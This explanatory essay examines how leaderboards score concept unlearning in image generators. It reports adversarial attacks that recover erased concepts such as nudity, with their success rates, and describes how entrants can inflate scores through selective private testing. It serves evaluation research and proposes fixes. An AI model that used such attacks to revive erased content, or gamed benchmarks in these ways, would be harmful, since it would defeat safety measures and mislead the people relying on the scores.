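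The tie-break also rewards making the smallest change that passes the test. A team could move all of its finished model's weights back towards the original, stopping just before the first test prompt failed. The entry would keep its accuracies and win the tie, but it could easily fail on a prompt outside the test. The tie-break also favours edits to a small part of the network, and Deng and colleagues found that such edits often leave the rest able to complete a picture of the concept. Exact ties should be rare, though, so the rule may never have decided a result.

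The prize for the three best teams was co-authorship of a paper about the challenge, provided they beat the organisers' baseline. The Genμ Challenge site promised to share the "state-of-the-art baselines" with the teams later, so entrants didn't know at first what they had to beat. The site gave three examples of the state of the art, including FADE, an unlearning method that the organiser Kartik Thakral had proposed with other researchers. If FADE served as a baseline, the organisers would have judged entrants against a method that one of them had helped develop.

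The workshop took place on 19 October 2025 (ICCV's *2nd Workshop and Challenge on Unlearning and Model Editing* (2025)). The abstract of Thakral and colleagues' paper from that month describes baselines from widely used methods but no results from entrants. As of April 2026, the organisers had not announced a winner on their site. The next edition was scheduled for 9 September 2026 (ECCV's *The 3rd Workshop and Challenge on Unlearning and Model Editing (U&ME)* (2026)).

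### A standard attack plus the best attack anyone has found

Researchers who study image classifiers faced unreliable robustness scores several years earlier. Their attacks change an image's pixels very slightly to make the classifier mislabel it. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under attack.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a leaderboard with more than 120 evaluations of image classifiers designed to resist adversarial attacks. They run a standard test called AutoAttack independently of each model's developers. It applies four attacks in sequence, each only to the images on which the earlier ones failed. A separate column gives the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each model, including with attacks that outsiders designed for that model.

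One model shows why both columns are useful. Its developers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, but AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%. When Croce and colleagues restarted one of AutoAttack's four attacks 30 times instead of once, accuracy fell to 7.40%.

A black-box attack raised suspicion by doing much better than the white-box attacks run before it. An attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so this pattern suggests that the white-box search has failed. The leaderboard now flags a model if the black-box attack lowers its robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the white-box attacks have run.

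A team submitting a new entry needs a public paper and a checkpoint, which it may share privately. Without the checkpoint, Croce and colleagues can list the team's own AutoAttack result for a while, but they mark it as unverified and may remove it. They also exclude models whose gradients are zero, models that behave randomly, and models that run an optimisation for every input, because these features often block standard attacks without making the model much more robust.

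Much of this would work for unlearning. The UnlearnDiffAtk board could keep its standard attack and add a column for the highest ASR anyone has demonstrated on the same prompts. AdvUnlearn's 21.13% for nudity would then probably have a much higher number next to it, since the embedding attack CCE reached 66.31% in another test. The board could also use the warning flag. If random text or a ready-made list of prompts beat the white-box search on some method, the maintainers would know that the search had gone wrong.

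The standard attack is still necessary even if outsiders can contribute. RobustML, an earlier site, relied entirely on outside researchers to test the defences it listed, and Croce and colleagues note that these tests were too infrequent to give a full picture.

RobustBench's limit on attackers and its "best known" column are harder to copy. Its attackers may change each pixel only by a small fixed amount, so anyone can check whether an attack follows the rules. Attacks on unlearned models have no such common limit. They may use five added tokens, a learned embedding or an inverted latent, which give the attacker quite different powers, so a "best known" column would need a separate entry for each type of access.

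The exclusions would also remove many of the methods an unlearning leaderboard is meant to compare. SAFREE, for example, uses a threshold to decide whether a token is a trigger, and a gradient can't pass through such a yes-or-no decision. UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded against it on 85.59% of the nudity prompts the maintainers attacked. Flagging such methods would therefore make more sense than banning them.

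*VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used benchmark of its kind but criticises it for lacking ordinary models as a reference. The eval-unlearn board has a similar gap because it lacks the base model.

### Private testing and the best of many tries

A leaderboard can test every entry correctly and still publish misleading scores if teams choose which results to show. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied this on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. A company could test several versions privately and publish only the best result. The study found that Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

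This raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good. Each score is partly luck, and the highest of several scores is likely to have had good luck:

E[max(β₁, …, β_N)] > E[β_k]

where β_k is the measured score of version k. Singh and colleagues tested the effect by entering the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

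Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that picks the higher score is exploiting that noise. With margins of about 21 points, choosing the better of two identical copies gains about six points on average.

Arena has a stronger argument about the size of the effect. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, and points out that new votes after the release gradually remove this gain. Singh and colleagues' simulation is less convincing than their experiment. They report gains of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 versions in another, and the result depends on how much variation they assume. Several of them also work for Cohere, which enters models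 on the leaderboard.

On unlearning boards, private testing is open to anyone rather than a privilege, because the attacks, prompts and scoring code are public. For the same reason, the maintainers can't know how many versions a team tried. Unlike Arena, these boards don't collect fresh data after publication, so a lucky result on the fixed list of prompts stays on the board.

Suppose a team tests ten versions of a method on 142 prompts, and each version has a true ASR of 20%. If their errors are independent, the lowest measured ASR will average about 15%. The real gain would be smaller because all ten versions face the same prompts. The effect is much larger in small samples. With only ten prompts, each version has an 11% chance of scoring 0%, and the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 68%.

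Some of this happens without any private testing, because the method in first place is more likely than others to have been lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimated the effect on 14 language-model benchmarks. Correcting for it changed the top score by more than one percentage point on seven of them, and on 12 the leader couldn't be reliably distinguished from at least one other model. The paper recommends correcting the scores and showing groups of models that are effectively tied.

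Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had in practice stopped showing voters 205 of 243 public models, although its official list of retired models named only 47. By April 2026, the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) included a public list of retired models and a log of changes to the method. Arena now finishes any test it starts on a public model and publishes the score. Companies can still test several unreleased versions and withdraw them, but if they release one, Arena treats its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

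### What maintainers could change

If an unlearning leaderboard used hidden prompts, getting lucky on the public ones would no longer help. Fresh votes do roughly the same for Arena. In 2025, the SemEval organisers used a related procedure for language models, in which teams submitted code and the organisers ran it.

A limit on submissions makes sense only if the prompts are hidden, because otherwise teams can test on their own machines as often as they like. Singh and colleagues suggested allowing each company at most three private versions at a time and banning the withdrawal of scores. An unlearning leaderboard could similarly accept one version of each method every few months and publish every result.

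Maintainers should also publish the settings and the result for each prompt. For UnlearnDiffAtk's nudity test, the results would be a list of 142 yes-or-no answers per method. That list would have shown whether the attack on MACE covered all the prompts, and it would allow paired comparisons. This would take the eval-unlearn maintainers hardly any extra work, because eval-learn already requires every measure to output a score for each image.

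Publishing the images would let outsiders apply a different detector and look for mistakes, but publishing them is difficult for the concepts that matter most. The Genμ organisers released prompts without images for ethical and legal reasons. For nudity or violence, maintainers could give the images to researchers on request and publish only the detector's scores.

Researchers should also be able to challenge an entry that overstates or understates how well a method works. An outside researcher may have found a stronger attack, or a method's developer may see that the maintainers used the wrong settings. Checking a new attack takes much less computing than finding one. If the researcher sends the altered prompts to the maintainers privately, the maintainers only need to generate one image for each. At ESD's speed, 142 prompts take about 18 minutes, compared with 62 GPU-hours for the original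 search.

Each correction needs a date and a reason, and the old score should remain visible. Without such a process, display errors can last a long time. *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)* (2024) reports that one leaderboard had a misaligned table for more than four months.

To reduce conflicts of interest, the maintainers could have another group test the maintainers' own method and ask rival developers to confirm the settings before publication. They could also label entries that nobody has confirmed, as RobustBench does with scores it hasn't verified. The Michigan State and Imperial College teams have five methods in common on their nudity boards, so they could start by exchanging settings for those and rerunning each other's tests.
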